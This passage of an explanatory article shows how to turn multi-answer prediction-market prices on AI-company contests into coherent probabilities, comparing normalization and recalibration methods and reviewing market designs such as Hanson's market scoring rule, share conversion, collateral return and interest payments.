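The listed probabilities should total 1 − u, where u is the chance that a company without a contract wins. A reader can estimate u from past editions of the event and the current leaderboard. If no bid in the order book is higher than the true probability of its answer, u can't be more than 1 minus the sum of the bids, which is 1 − 0.94, or 6%.

If the reader sets u at 2%, the simplest way to include it is to work out the six probabilities as if one of these companies had to win, then multiply each by 0.98. A company at 60% would finish at 58.8%. If the event has an "any other company" contract, its price already covers the possibility that none of the six wins, so u is zero.

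### Adjust for the wait

Gebele and Matthes correct a near-certain share's price P by dividing it by the discount factor D, today's value of $1 paid at settlement, and capping the result at 1:

adjusted price = min(1, P/D).

For an unlikely answer, the near-certain share is NO. A NO share on E costs 96 cents at the midpoint. At 4.36% a year, the middle of their three average returns, D is 0.9975 for a three-week wait. The adjusted NO price is 96.24 cents, so E's probability falls from 4% to 3.76%. The 0.24-cent change is much smaller than a 4-cent spread, so the example can ignore it.

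With six months to go, D would be 0.979 and E would fall to 1.9%. The wait could then explain the entire 9-cent excess if the exchange had no conversion. To remove it, apply the correction to all six NO prices:

p<sub>i</sub> = 1 − (1 − P<sub>i</sub>)/D,

where P<sub>i</sub> is the YES price of answer i. For n answers with a price sum of S, these probabilities total 1 when D = (n − S)/(n − 1). Here that is 4.91/5 = 0.982, equivalent to a return of 3.7% a year, which is well within the range that Gebele and Matthes estimated. Company A would then have a 61.3% chance and E 2.2%.

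On Polymarket, the same calculation would overcorrect prices in a one-winner event that allows conversion. Gebele and Matthes show that conversion divides the discount among the outsiders, so a near-certain NO share should cost about 1 − (1 − D)/(n − 1). For six answers and a six-month wait, the discount is 0.4 cents per outsider instead of 2.1 cents.

If the reader scales the YES prices to total 1, dividing them all by D first has no effect, because D cancels. Even the correct adjustment for D is approximate, because estimates of D include any remaining doubt about the outcome.

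### Four ways to remove nine points

Normalization makes the six numbers total 100%. The methods differ in how they divide the 9-point cut.

| Method | Formula | Where the excess is assumed to be |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional scaling | p<sub>i</sub> = P<sub>i</sub>/S | The same percentage of every price |
| Equal subtraction | p<sub>i</sub> = P<sub>i</sub> − (S − 1)/n | The same number of cents in every price |
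| Power method | p<sub>i</sub> = P<sub>i</sub><sup>k</sup> | A larger percentage of low prices |
| Shin's method | p<sub>i</sub> = [√(z² + 4(1 − z)P<sub>i</sub>²/S) − z] / [2(1 − z)] | A bookmaker's protection against insiders |

In the last two methods, the reader tries values of k or z until the probabilities total 1. A spreadsheet can do this automatically. For this event, k is 1.076 and z is 0.019.

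| Company | Midpoint | Proportional | Shin | Power | Equal subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 56.9 | 59.0 | 59.8 | 60.5 |
| B | 24 | 22.0 | 22.3 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| C | 10 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| D | 5 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| E and F, each | 4 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

Proportional scaling takes 8.3% off every price, so A loses 5.1 of the 9 points. Equal subtraction takes 1.5 points off each company's price, which hardly affects A's but cuts E's by more than a third. The power method takes about 4% off A's price and 22% off E's.

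Shin's method comes from a model of a bookmaker who can't tell which customers have inside information. As *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (2018) describes it, the bookmaker sets odds to maximize expected profit, and insiders supply a share z of the betting. The z of 1.9% in this example shouldn't be read as an estimate of insider trading, because nobody sets all six prices together on an exchange with separate order books.

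Proportional scaling is the easiest method, and it is exactly right if bettors lose the same percentage on every outcome. But Whelan points out in *Calculating the Bookmaker's Profit Margin* that betting markets usually don't meet that condition. In this event, proportional scaling also puts A at 56.9%, below the 58-cent bid, though selling at 58 would earn almost nothing after Polymarket's fee. The other three methods give every company a probability between its bid and ask.

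Equal subtraction can produce negative probabilities. If a seventh company traded at 1 cent, the total would be 110 cents and the method would subtract 1.43 cents from each price, leaving that company at −0.43%. The usual remedy is to set the negative probability to zero and divide the remaining excess among the other companies.

With only two outcomes, equal subtraction and Shin's method give identical results, according to documentation on the R Project's site. For example, buying A's YES share costs 66 cents and its NO share 42, a total of 108. Subtracting 4 from each to bring the total to 100 gives 62 and 38, the two midpoints. Anyone who quotes a contract's midpoint has therefore already made this adjustment to its two sides.

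For AI events with many low-priced answers, the power method is a reasonable default. It can't produce a negative probability, and it reduces unlikely answers by a larger percentage than likely ones, as the favorite-longshot bias suggests it should.

### What tests on sports odds found

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from bookmakers' odds. Štrumbelj (2016), in *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds*, found that proportional scaling gives biased probabilities. The choice between proportional scaling, Shin's method and a regression model was enough to reverse conclusions about how uncertain sporting contests are.

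*Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) reports a much larger test, covering 90,014 football matches from the 2012 to 2024 seasons. The paper converts the odds of five bookmakers into probabilities and compares them with the results using log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the result that occurred. A lower log loss is better.

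| Bookmaker | Proportional | Shin | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet365 | 1.00372 | 1.00336 | 1.00334 |
| Bet&Win | 1.00417 | 1.00356 | 1.00350 |
| Interwetten | 1.00575 | 1.00477 | 1.00455 |
| Pinnacle | 1.00449 | 1.00432 | 1.00431 |
| William Hill | 1.00425 | 1.00360 | 1.00349 |

Proportional scaling did worst at all five bookmakers. The power method, which Clarke, Kovalchik and Ingram described in 2017, did best of these three, though its lead over Shin's method was sometimes tiny. Its largest gain over proportional scaling was at Interwetten, where it raised the typical probability given to the actual result only from 36.58% to 36.62%.

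Goto and colleagues also proposed their own method, which subtracts an amount proportional to √(1 − P<sub>i</sub>) from each price. It would put company A at 61.0%. Their method was the most accurate at three bookmakers, and the power method beat it at the other two. Like equal subtraction, Goto and colleagues' method can produce negative probabilities. That almost never happened in football, where a match has three possible results, but it could happen often in a fifteen-company AI event with several prices below 1 cent.

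The methods that cut the probabilities of unlikely results most heavily often predicted too few draws, while proportional scaling predicted about the right number. Goto and colleagues suggest that draws have a weaker favorite-longshot bias than wins. A market on an AI event might have a similar exception. People may overpay for a famous company that is unlikely to win but not for "any other company", and a formula that uses only the price would cut both equally.

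Since 2025, nobody seems to have published a comparison of these methods on prediction-market events with several answers. The football results may not apply to these events, because bookmakers deliberately add a margin to their odds, while midpoints on an exchange can add up to more than 100% just because spreads are wide.

In the most closely related recent study, *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) examined 23 million Kalshi trades on who would win sports matches, along with parlays, which pay only if several such bets all win. Parlays cost more than the product of the separate prices, and the excess grew with the number of bets. This was true even when the separate prices were almost perfectly calibrated. To estimate the chance that two unrelated events both happen, a reader should therefore multiply their corrected probabilities instead of relying on the price of a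 combined contract.

### Projection and the nearest coherent forecast

Normalization works only when one answer wins. Projection also handles deadlines and other linked contracts. It finds the coherent probabilities closest to the prices, usually by minimizing the total squared change,

Σ(p<sub>i</sub> − P<sub>i</sub>)²,

while obeying whatever rules apply to the event. If a listing by September costs 30 cents and the same listing by December costs 25, the nearest coherent pair is 27.5% for both. In an event with one winner, the probabilities must total 1 and none can be negative. The nearest set is then the result of equal subtraction, with zeros for any answers that would otherwise go negative.

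A weighted version can account for how reliable each quote is. The reader divides each squared change by the square of half that contract's spread, so prices with wide spreads change the most. In the example, half the spread is 4 cents for A, 3 for B and 2 for each of the others. A falls by 3.5 points to 58.5%, B by 2.0 to 22.0%, and the others by 0.9 each. Each of the six results stays between that contract's bid and ask.

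Projection also comes with a guarantee. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) prove that for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that scores better whatever happens. If a forecast is already coherent, no other forecast scores at least as well in every outcome. The theorem holds for any continuous proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. A proper rule gives forecasters their best expected score only if they state the probability they really believe.

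A market with two answers, priced at 70 and 50 cents, illustrates the idea behind the proof. On a graph, this forecast is the point (0.7, 0.5). The two possible results are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every coherent forecast lies on the line between them. The nearest point on that line is (0.6, 0.4), which is closer to both ends than the original forecast is. The total squared error therefore falls whichever answer wins, from 0.34 to 0.32 for the first and from 0.74 to 0.72 for the second.

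With more answers, the line becomes the set of all weighted averages of the possible results. For other scoring rules, the proof uses a different measure of distance, so the nearest coherent forecast changes. A logarithmic score applied to each contract would give A a probability of 58.5%, compared with 60.5% from equal subtraction. Predd and colleagues also allow each answer to have its own scoring rule, so the weighted version has the same guarantee if the score uses the same weights. *Domination and Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) summarizes later proofs that don't assume the total penalty is a sum of separate penalties for each answer.

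The guaranteed improvement can be very small. In the six-company event, equal subtraction lowers each price by 0.015, so the total squared error falls by 6 × 0.015² = 0.00135 whoever wins. The original midpoints have a total squared error of 0.218 if A wins and 1.378 if E wins, so the reduction is less than 1% in either case.

Better information would reduce the error far more than projection does. If the true chances were 80, 10, 5, 2, 1.5 and 1.5%, a forecaster who knew them would have an expected error 0.055 lower than that of the projected prices, which is about 40 times the guaranteed gain from projection. Projection can't find those chances because it uses only the prices and the rules of probability.

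The theorem also allows some coherent forecasts to be less accurate than the original prices. For example, proportional scaling makes the six probabilities total 100%, but if A wins, their squared error is 0.248, compared with 0.218 for the incoherent midpoints.

### Recalibrate with a record that fits

Recalibration uses the results of past contracts to correct the favorite-longshot bias. The standard formula is

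logit(p′) = a + b logit(p),

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The slope b is the calibration slope that Le measured, which moves probabilities away from 50% if it is above 1. The intercept a raises or lowers all of them, which can correct a general tendency for YES to cost too much. If a is zero, the formula becomes

p′ = p<sup>b</sup> / [p<sup>b</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>b</sup>].

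The formula treats each contract separately, so the reader has to normalize the results for a one-winner event again. This second normalization can have a large effect. The table starts from the proportionally scaled probabilities, applies three of Le's slopes for Kalshi contracts between a week and a month from closing, and sets *a* to zero.

| Slope | Total after recalibration | A, final | B, final | C, final | E, final |
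|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 (crypto) | 94% | 61.0% | 21.4% | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| 1.42 (finance) | 81% | 73.8% | 17.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| 1.83 (politics) | 74% | 84.6% | 12.2% | 2.0% | 0.3% |

The finance slope raises A's probability only from 56.9% to 59.7%. Scaling the total up from 81% to 100% then adds 14 points. With the politics slope, a company whose midpoint was 62 cents ends up with an 85% chance.

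The recalibrated probabilities total 74%, which implies that none of the six companies would win in about a quarter of such events. That is impossible if one of them must win, so either the slope is too steep for this kind of event or the formula needs an intercept. Le advises keeping the intercept unless it is close to zero.

He also fitted his slopes to raw trade prices. Applying them to the raw midpoints gives totals of 103, 91 and 85%, but the final figure for A changes by less than a percentage point. Only the crypto slope gives a total near 100% from both starting points. Its 61.0% for A is also close to the power method's 59.8%.

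There are several reasons not to apply a slope from politics or sport to an AI event. When Le estimated the relationship between price and probability without assuming a formula, a price of 75 cents corresponded to a probability of 88.6% in politics and 69.1% in weather. His model of the slopes did fairly well at predicting individual missing combinations of subject, time and trade size, but poorly when he left out a whole subject, and AI is missing from his estimates as a whole subject. Even within politics, slopes ranged from 0.54 for some contracts on the Trump administration to 4.02 for some on governors' races. The 4-cent prices of two companies in the example are also below the lowest price he used.

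Calibration also varies with time to closing within a single subject. Moshrefi found that Kalshi's sports prices were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life, but that calibration worsened sharply as closing approached. Using a slope estimated from final prices to adjust a forecast from two weeks earlier could therefore make that forecast worse.

The best solution would be to fit a and b to settled AI contracts, using prices from the same length of time before closing. This needs many separate events, because thousands of trades on one leaderboard contest still have only one result. When Le accounted for links between trades in the same event, the standard errors of his slopes were about 50 times larger than if he had treated every trade as independent.

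For events with several answers, Goto and colleagues have a more suitable formula. It raises every price to the same power and then scales the results to total 1:

p<sub>i</sub> = P<sub>i</sub><sup>k</sup> / ΣP<sub>j</sub><sup>k</sup>.

The plain power method chooses k so that the probabilities sum to 100%. This version estimates k from past results, then scales the probabilities to sum to 100%. With two answers, it is the same as logistic recalibration with no intercept. The best values of k for the five football bookmakers were between 1.06 and 1.15, which would put A between 59% and 63%. These values are only a rough guide because they come from football, but they keep A inside the 58–64% range set by the order book.

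### Correct each error once

A slope fitted to past prices already includes any effect of the wait for settlement, so a reader who adjusts for the wait before applying that slope corrects for that effect twice.

A separate contract might trade at 10 cents six months before settlement. Le's slope for finance contracts more than a month from closing is 1.20, which turns 10% into 6.7%. If the reader first takes off the full discount for the wait, the price falls to 8.1 cents, and the slope turns that into 5.1%. The total correction grows from 3.3 to 4.9 points without any new evidence. To use both corrections safely, the reader would have to fit the slope to prices already adjusted for the wait.

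The power method and Shin's method overlap with recalibration in the same way, since both already cut unlikely answers by a larger percentage than likely ones. Applying the finance slope after the power method would put A at 76.5%, compared with 73.8% after proportional scaling. If a suitable slope exists, the reader should normalize proportionally, recalibrate and normalize again. There is no suitable slope for AI events, so the power method alone is safer for them.

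### Combine exchanges last

If a second exchange lists the same answers under the same rules, the reader can correct each set of prices separately and then average them:

p<sub>i</sub> = w q<sub>i</sub> + (1 − w) r<sub>i</sub>,

where q<sub>i</sub> and r<sub>i</sub> are the two exchanges' probabilities for answer i, and w is the weight on the first exchange. With the same w for every answer, the average of two coherent sets is coherent. Choosing a different weight for each company can break this.

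Suppose the second exchange's corrected probabilities are 62, 20, 9, 4, 3 and 2%, and its spreads are half as wide as the first's. One rule of thumb weights each exchange in proportion to 1 divided by the square of its spread, so the first gets 20% and the second 80%. This assumes that the two exchanges' errors are independent, which they probably aren't, because many traders on both react to the same news.

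| Company | First exchange, power method | Second exchange | Average | After 2% for an unlisted winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8 | 62 | 61.6 | 60.3 |
| B | 21.5 | 20 | 20.3 | 19.9 |
| C | 8.4 | 9 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| D | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| E | 3.1 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| F | 3.1 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Unlisted company | – | – | – | 2.0 |

If the first exchange used a tiebreak and the second paid nobody in a tie, their contracts would cover different events, and averaging the prices would not estimate the probability of either one. The reader would have to estimate the chance of each kind of tie and adjust one set of prices, or report the two figures separately.

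The decimals in the last column help with checking the arithmetic, but the evidence doesn't support that much precision. The estimates for A range from 57 to 61% across the four normalization methods alone, so a reader shouldn't be more exact than "about 60%".

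## Which market designs keep prices coherent?

Readers have to rescale the prices on Polymarket and Kalshi because each answer trades in its own order book. An exchange can avoid this by pricing all the answers together, or it can make errors cheaper for traders to correct. Both approaches have drawbacks, and neither stops people from overpaying for unlikely answers.

### One market maker for the whole event

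The economist Robin Hanson devised the best-known way to price all the answers together, the logarithmic market scoring rule. Traders deal with a computer program, called an automated market maker, instead of with one another. The program sets its prices from the number of YES shares it has sold on each answer, written q<sub>i</sub> for answer i, using the cost function

C(q) = b ln(Σ e<sup>q<sub>i</sub>/b</sup>).

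A trade that changes the quantities from q to q′ costs C(q′) − C(q). The number b, which the exchange chooses, determines how much trading it takes to move a price. The price of a very small purchase is the rate at which C rises with q<sub>i</sub>:

p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>q<sub>i</sub>/b</sup> / Σ e<sup>q<sub>j</sub>/b</sup>.

Every price has the same denominator, and the numerators add up to it, so the prices always total 1.

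Suppose three companies are competing, b is 100 and nobody has traded yet. Each company's price is 33.3 cents. A trader who buys 50 shares of A pays 100 ln(e<sup>0.5</sup> + 2) − 100 ln 3, which is $19.58, or about 39 cents a share. A's price rises to 45.2 cents, and B and C each fall to 27.4 cents without anyone trading them. If A wins, the trader's profit is $30.42, which is b times the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's new price to its old one. The rule is named after this logarithmic reward.

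The program can lose only a limited amount of money. If answer i wins, the program pays out q<sub>i</sub> dollars and has collected C(q) − C(0). C(q) is never less than q<sub>i</sub>, so the loss can't exceed C(0), which is b ln n for n answers. With three companies and a b of 100, the limit is $109.86.

The exchange's largest possible loss grows with the depth it wants to offer. Raising a company's price from 10 to 20 cents costs a buyer b ln(0.9/0.8), or about 0.118b. For that move to cost $1,000, b must be about 8,490, which makes the largest possible loss on a fifteen-company event about $23,000. The actual loss will usually be close to that, because traders tend to push the winner's price to nearly $1 before settlement. The Anthropic valuation event had $319,365 of trading in early November 2026. Polymarket's current taker fee is always less than 5% of the money traded, so that much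 trading would bring in less than $16,000 in fees.

Better starting prices reduce the usual loss. If the program starts the eventual winner at 65 cents instead of one fifteenth of a dollar, it loses at most b ln(1/0.65), or about $3,700. But if an outsider that started at 1 cent wins, the loss can reach about $39,000.

### Why the large exchanges use order books

Polymarket started with automated market makers, but they gave each contract its own pool of shares instead of using Hanson's rule, so nothing kept the prices in an event adding up to $1. Gebele and colleagues found that some errors in those early events lasted more than a day.

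The pools were also a poor investment for the people who funded them. In a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Parshant (2025) found that supplying offers was much more profitable in the order books that replaced the pools. When a price moves, a pool sells the shares that are gaining value and accumulates those that are losing it. This "impermanent loss" consumed most of the providers' potential profit, and many providers withdrew their money before settlement to limit it. A program using Hanson's rule has the same weakness as the pools because it can't change its quotes when news arrives, as makers in an order book can.

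Order books need subsidies too. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* describes daily payments to market makers, based on a score of ((v − s)/v)² per share, where s is an order's distance from the midpoint and v is the largest distance that qualifies. If v is 3 cents, an order 1 cent away scores four times as much as one 2 cents away. Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions* set out a program that started in March 2024 and required participants to keep offers in designated contracts during specified hours. Such programs narrow the spread on each contract separately, so they help coherence only indirectly.

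Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, gives each company a separate pool but keeps the total of their probabilities at 100%. When a user buys YES on company A, the site spends part of the user's money on YES shares in A's pool and the rest on equal numbers of NO shares in every other company. It then turns those NO shares into cash and more YES shares on A, using the same identity as Polymarket's conversion. The site chooses the split so that the probabilities still total 100% after the trade, in effect doing the arbitrage as part of every purchase. The pools still lose to better-informed traders, but that matters less with play money.

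### Keeping related events consistent

A market maker's prices for one event can still be inconsistent with its prices for another. Hanson's solution was to price every combination of results and let people trade on any statement about them. The price of a statement is the sum of the prices of the combinations that would make it true.

An "on" contract pays if Google is first on Arena on December 31, and a "by" contract pays if it reaches first place by that date. There are three possible results: Google is first on the day (15%), it was first earlier but not on the day (62%), or it never gets there (23%). The "by" contract covers the first two, so it costs 77 cents. If someone buys the "on" contract until its price reaches 25 cents, Hanson's rule scales the other two results down in proportion, to 54.7% and 20.3%. The "by" contract then rises to 79.7 cents even though nobody traded it, and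 it can never cost less than the "on" contract.

The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Fifty yes-or-no contracts have about 1.1 quadrillion possible combinations of results. Pricing a statement means adding up the weights of all the combinations that satisfy it, and the program can't always take a shortcut. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008), by Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, proves that for some simple kinds of bet this is as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle.

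*A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* (Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock, 2012) proposes a compromise. Its program prices small groups of contracts separately, then looks for prices that break the rules linking the groups. If a contract on OpenAI listing by September costs 30 cents and one on it listing by December costs 25, the program sells the September contract and buys the December one against its own pricing formulas until the contradiction disappears. Checking a list of rules avoids having to check every combination of outcomes, but the program can miss contradictions that the list doesn't cover. The paper tests the program on survey data containing hundreds of thousands of complex predictions about the 2008 US presidential election, not on a real-money market.

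Polymarket now sells combinations, called Combos, without pricing them jointly. A Combo's YES share pays only if every part comes true. Each Combo trades as its own YES and NO pair, which adds another price that can be inconsistent with the rest. If a Combo has two parts priced at 62 and 70 cents, a coherent price for it must lie between 32 and 62 cents.

### Giving traders their money back sooner

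Exchanges that keep separate order books can still make arbitrage cheaper. Polymarket's conversion already does this for complete NO sets, and nearly all the remaining errors are complete YES sets that cost less than $1. Gebele and colleagues wrote a prototype that adds a conversion for those YES sets.

A trader who holds YES on C could add $1 and exchange both for NO on A and NO on B. The program creates a YES and NO pair for A and another for B, which together require $2. The trader's dollar covers half of that. The other half comes from retiring the two new YES shares along with the trader's YES on C, since the three form a complete set worth $1. A trader with YES on all three companies could exchange them for $1. If the set cost 93 cents, the trader would make the 7-cent profit, before fees, immediately instead of at settlement.

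The reverse exchange takes only slightly more computation than the existing one. Blockchains measure computation in units called gas, and the difference is about 63,095 units, however many answers an event has. That adds about 10% for an event with five answers and 0.25% for one with 196. But the gas needed for conversion in either direction rises steeply with the number of answers, from about 0.7 million units for five to 25.3 million for 196.

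Two-way conversion would remove the wait but not the spreads or fees. In the Anthropic valuation event, the asks totaled $1.14, so nobody could have profited by buying a complete YES set and cashing it in. The prototype would help most in busy events with narrow spreads and a long time to run.

Polymarket's *Manage Positions* describes no way to cash in a complete set of YES shares, one for each answer in an event. Combos may allow something similar, since Dune lists "convert_to_yes_basket" and "merge_from_yes_basket" among the actions in its Combos data, but the names alone aren't enough to establish what those actions do.

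On Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based exchange, traders can get the same result by combining operations. To turn YES on C into NO on A and B, a trader splits $2 into YES and NO pairs for A and B, then merges the two new YES shares with the one on C to get $1 back. The net cost is again $1, but the trader needs the second dollar temporarily, and a price could move between the steps. In mid-2026, Hyperliquid still listed events with several answers as a planned addition. Its first contract was a daily yes-or-no question on the price of Bitcoin.

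Kalshi releases the guaranteed payout early and leaves the trader's shares unchanged. In its example, NO on Hillary Clinton as Secretary of State costs 60 cents and NO on John Kerry costs 70. They can't both get the job, so at least one share must pay $1, and the exchange takes 30 cents from the trader instead of $1.30. The holder later receives another dollar if both shares win and nothing more if only one does. This is safe even if the list of candidates is incomplete, whereas a set of YES shares could then all lose, leaving no guaranteed dollar to release.

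Kalshi also applies the rule to thresholds, which Polymarket's conversion doesn't cover. Suppose a trader buys YES on more than 1 million airport check-ins in a day for 80 cents and NO on more than 3 million for 70 cents. At least one of the contracts will pay $1, so the trader puts up only 50 cents. The same would work for contracts on whether an AI company's valuation exceeds $1 trillion or $2 trillion. But collateral return is off by default, and traders who use it may be unable to sell the shares later.

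Polymarket's US exchange has its own version, but traders can't use the released money to increase a position in the same event. This makes it less useful for correcting prices, because fixing a large error requires them to add more money.

| Design | Speeds up correction of totals above $1 | Speeds up correction of totals below $1 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket's conversion | Yes | No | Works in one direction |
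| Two-way prototype | Yes | Yes | Not in use, and needs a final list of answers |
| Hyperliquid's operations | Yes | Yes | Several steps and temporary extra cash |
| Kalshi's collateral return | Yes | Usually not | Optional, and may block later sales |
| Polymarket US's collateral return | Yes | No | Released money can't go back into the event |

Exchanging shares for cash before settlement is safe only if the results later agree with one another. ChainSecurity notes that Polymarket's dispute system could in principle settle every answer as NO, or several as YES. Polymarket therefore restricts who can create these events and keeps an emergency power to correct such results.

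### When a new AI company appears

The list of answers must also stay complete, which is difficult in an event on AI companies. Suppose an event has contracts on A, B and "other", and the exchange holds $3 in total to back one YES and NO pair on each. A trader cashes in the three YES shares for $1, leaving $2 for the holders of the three NO shares. That is enough if A, B or "other" wins, because one NO share then loses. But if the exchange later adds company D as a separate answer and D wins, all three NO shares pay $1 each and the exchange is $1 short.

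When Polymarket assigns a placeholder contract to a late entrant, "other" covers fewer outcomes. This does no harm under the existing conversion, because the trader also receives YES shares on the placeholders and is covered if one becomes a real contender. The reverse exchange is riskier because an unnamed placeholder can't win, which makes a NO share on it equivalent to cash. Gebele and colleagues warn that issuing such shares would create unbacked value. Their prototype therefore needs a final list of active answers, which Polymarket's current program doesn't keep.

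Changing what "other" means also hurts the people who hold it. If "other" costs 8 cents and 5 cents reflect the chances of one promising laboratory, listing that laboratory separately leaves "other" worth 3 cents, although nobody's forecast has changed. Polymarket advises traders to avoid the contract for this reason, which makes its price a poor estimate of the chance that an unlisted company wins.

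Manifold avoids this loss by adjusting people's holdings. Anyone with YES on "other" also receives YES on the new answer, and anyone with NO on "other" receives YES on all the existing answers. Both positions still pay in the same circumstances. A real-money exchange could do the same, but it would have to update every account and cancel old offers for "other" at the moment it added the answer.

### Paying interest on locked money

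Kalshi currently pays 3.50% annual interest on cash and open positions to offset the cost of waiting for settlement. It pays only US customers whose balance averages at least $250 over the month, and it values their positions at the last traded price. The rate was 4.05% at launch in October 2024 and can change at any time.

A year before settlement, a company with no chance of winning can still trade at 4 cents if traders could earn 4.2% a year elsewhere. This interest lowers that price to about 0.7 cents. *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*, a post about Kalshi's announcement on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, predicted this kind of improvement for candidates with no chance who traded at 4 or 5 cents.

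Polymarket's program is narrower. In March 2026, it was paying 4.00% a year on 13 events, all about elections, political leaders or the war in Ukraine. None concerned AI companies. Polymarket funds the payments from its treasury and can change the rate or cap the payments.

Paying interest on only some events could worsen pricing in the others. A trader can hold both YES and NO in an eligible event and earn 4% whatever the result. Gebele and Matthes note that this trader might then want a higher return before tying up money in an event without rewards, though they don't yet see this clearly in the data. They would rather pay interest on contracts that traders can't convert, since conversion already frees much of the money in the others. By that argument, it makes more sense to pay interest on a long deadline contract on an AI company going public than on a monthly best-model event.

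### What simulated traders can show

We can't yet tell from historical data how much interest helps, because few long contracts have run from start to finish with interest. Maresca tested it in the simulation that produced the 0.72-point bias, comparing four-day and two-year contracts, each with and without interest, in 100 separate markets per combination.

Each market had ten traders, all run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with $10,000 each. The true chance of YES was either 5% or 95%. The traders didn't know this chance, but each saw the results of 200 random draws made with that probability. They traded for ten rounds and then divided their remaining cash between a safe investment earning 4% a year and a riskier one expected to earn 10%.

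| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in final price (points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in the market | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Final spread (cents) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Interest reduced the extra error caused by a long wait by 83%, from 0.72 to 0.12 points. That estimate is imprecise, since the reported p-value of 0.022 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.1 points for the 0.60-point reduction. The effect on participation was much larger and clearer. But even with interest, spreads remained about a cent wider in the two-year markets.

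The versions of the simulation differed only in the wait and the interest, so they are good evidence that interest can draw money into long-term contracts when traders weigh their alternatives sensibly.

Maresca's simulation is weaker evidence about the size of the price error on a real exchange. Maresca's extension of an earlier theoretical model predicted a bias of about 6 points, and Page and Clemen's estimates from Intrade ranged from 4.7 to 10.9 points. The simulated traders were ten copies of one model, and Maresca dropped the most cautious type after pilot runs because it rarely traded, which probably raised participation in every version. Each market also had only one yes-or-no contract, so the results can't show whether paying interest would bring the total price of contracts on fifteen companies closer to 100%.

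### Clearer and fewer contracts

Exchanges can add an "any other company" contract with a fixed meaning without building a new trading system. This makes the list of outcomes exhaustive, so a total price below $1 becomes as informative as one above it. It would have helped in Kalshi's coding-model event, where all nine contracts paid nothing if an unlisted company won. But the added contract needs its own buy and sell orders, and if nobody trades it, it can show a meaningless price of 50 cents, as Polymarket's did.

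Exchanges could also agree on definitions. For a best-model event, they would need the same leaderboard, style setting, time for checking the leaderboard, tie rule and plan for an outage. Differences between their prices would then reflect trading costs and access, not different questions. Shared definitions would also make it much safer to buy YES on one exchange and NO on another. But each exchange would give up some control over its rules, and a badly written definition would cause problems on every exchange that used it.

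An exchange that lists fewer answers can put more of its subsidy into each one. If it has $300 a day to reward makers, it can give $20 to each of fifteen contracts, or $50 to each of six (five named companies and "other"). Under Hanson's rule, going from fifteen answers to six reduces the largest possible loss by about a third, from 2.71b to 1.79b. Zang and colleagues' estimates imply that halving the number of answers would make a complete YES set about 4 cents cheaper. However, readers would no longer see separate odds for companies grouped under "other", such as Meta or Mistral.

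Merging the least likely answers isn't enough by itself. In the Anthropic valuation event, the four contracts with midpoints below 2 cents accounted for only 4 of the 26.2 cents between the bid and ask totals. A shorter list would help there only if market makers used the money it freed to narrow the spreads on the more likely ranges.

### Coherent prices that still overrate outsiders

In the earlier example, the favorite has a 76% chance and twelve outsiders have 2% each. Suppose a market maker using Hanson's rule with a b of 8,490 starts at those prices, and people who like long shots spend about $1,460 buying the outsiders until each costs 3 cents. The favorite's price automatically falls to 64 cents. The total is still 100%, so readers can't tell from the prices that the favorite is 12 points too low. With separate order books, the total might have risen to 112%, which would at least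 have shown readers that the prices were wrong.

A trader who knew the true chances could restore the favorite's price to 76 cents by spending about $3,440 on it. The expected profit would be about $280, but the trader would have a 24% chance of losing the whole $3,440 because an outsider won. An exchange can make that bet more attractive by paying interest and cutting fees, but somebody still has to know the true chances and take the risk.
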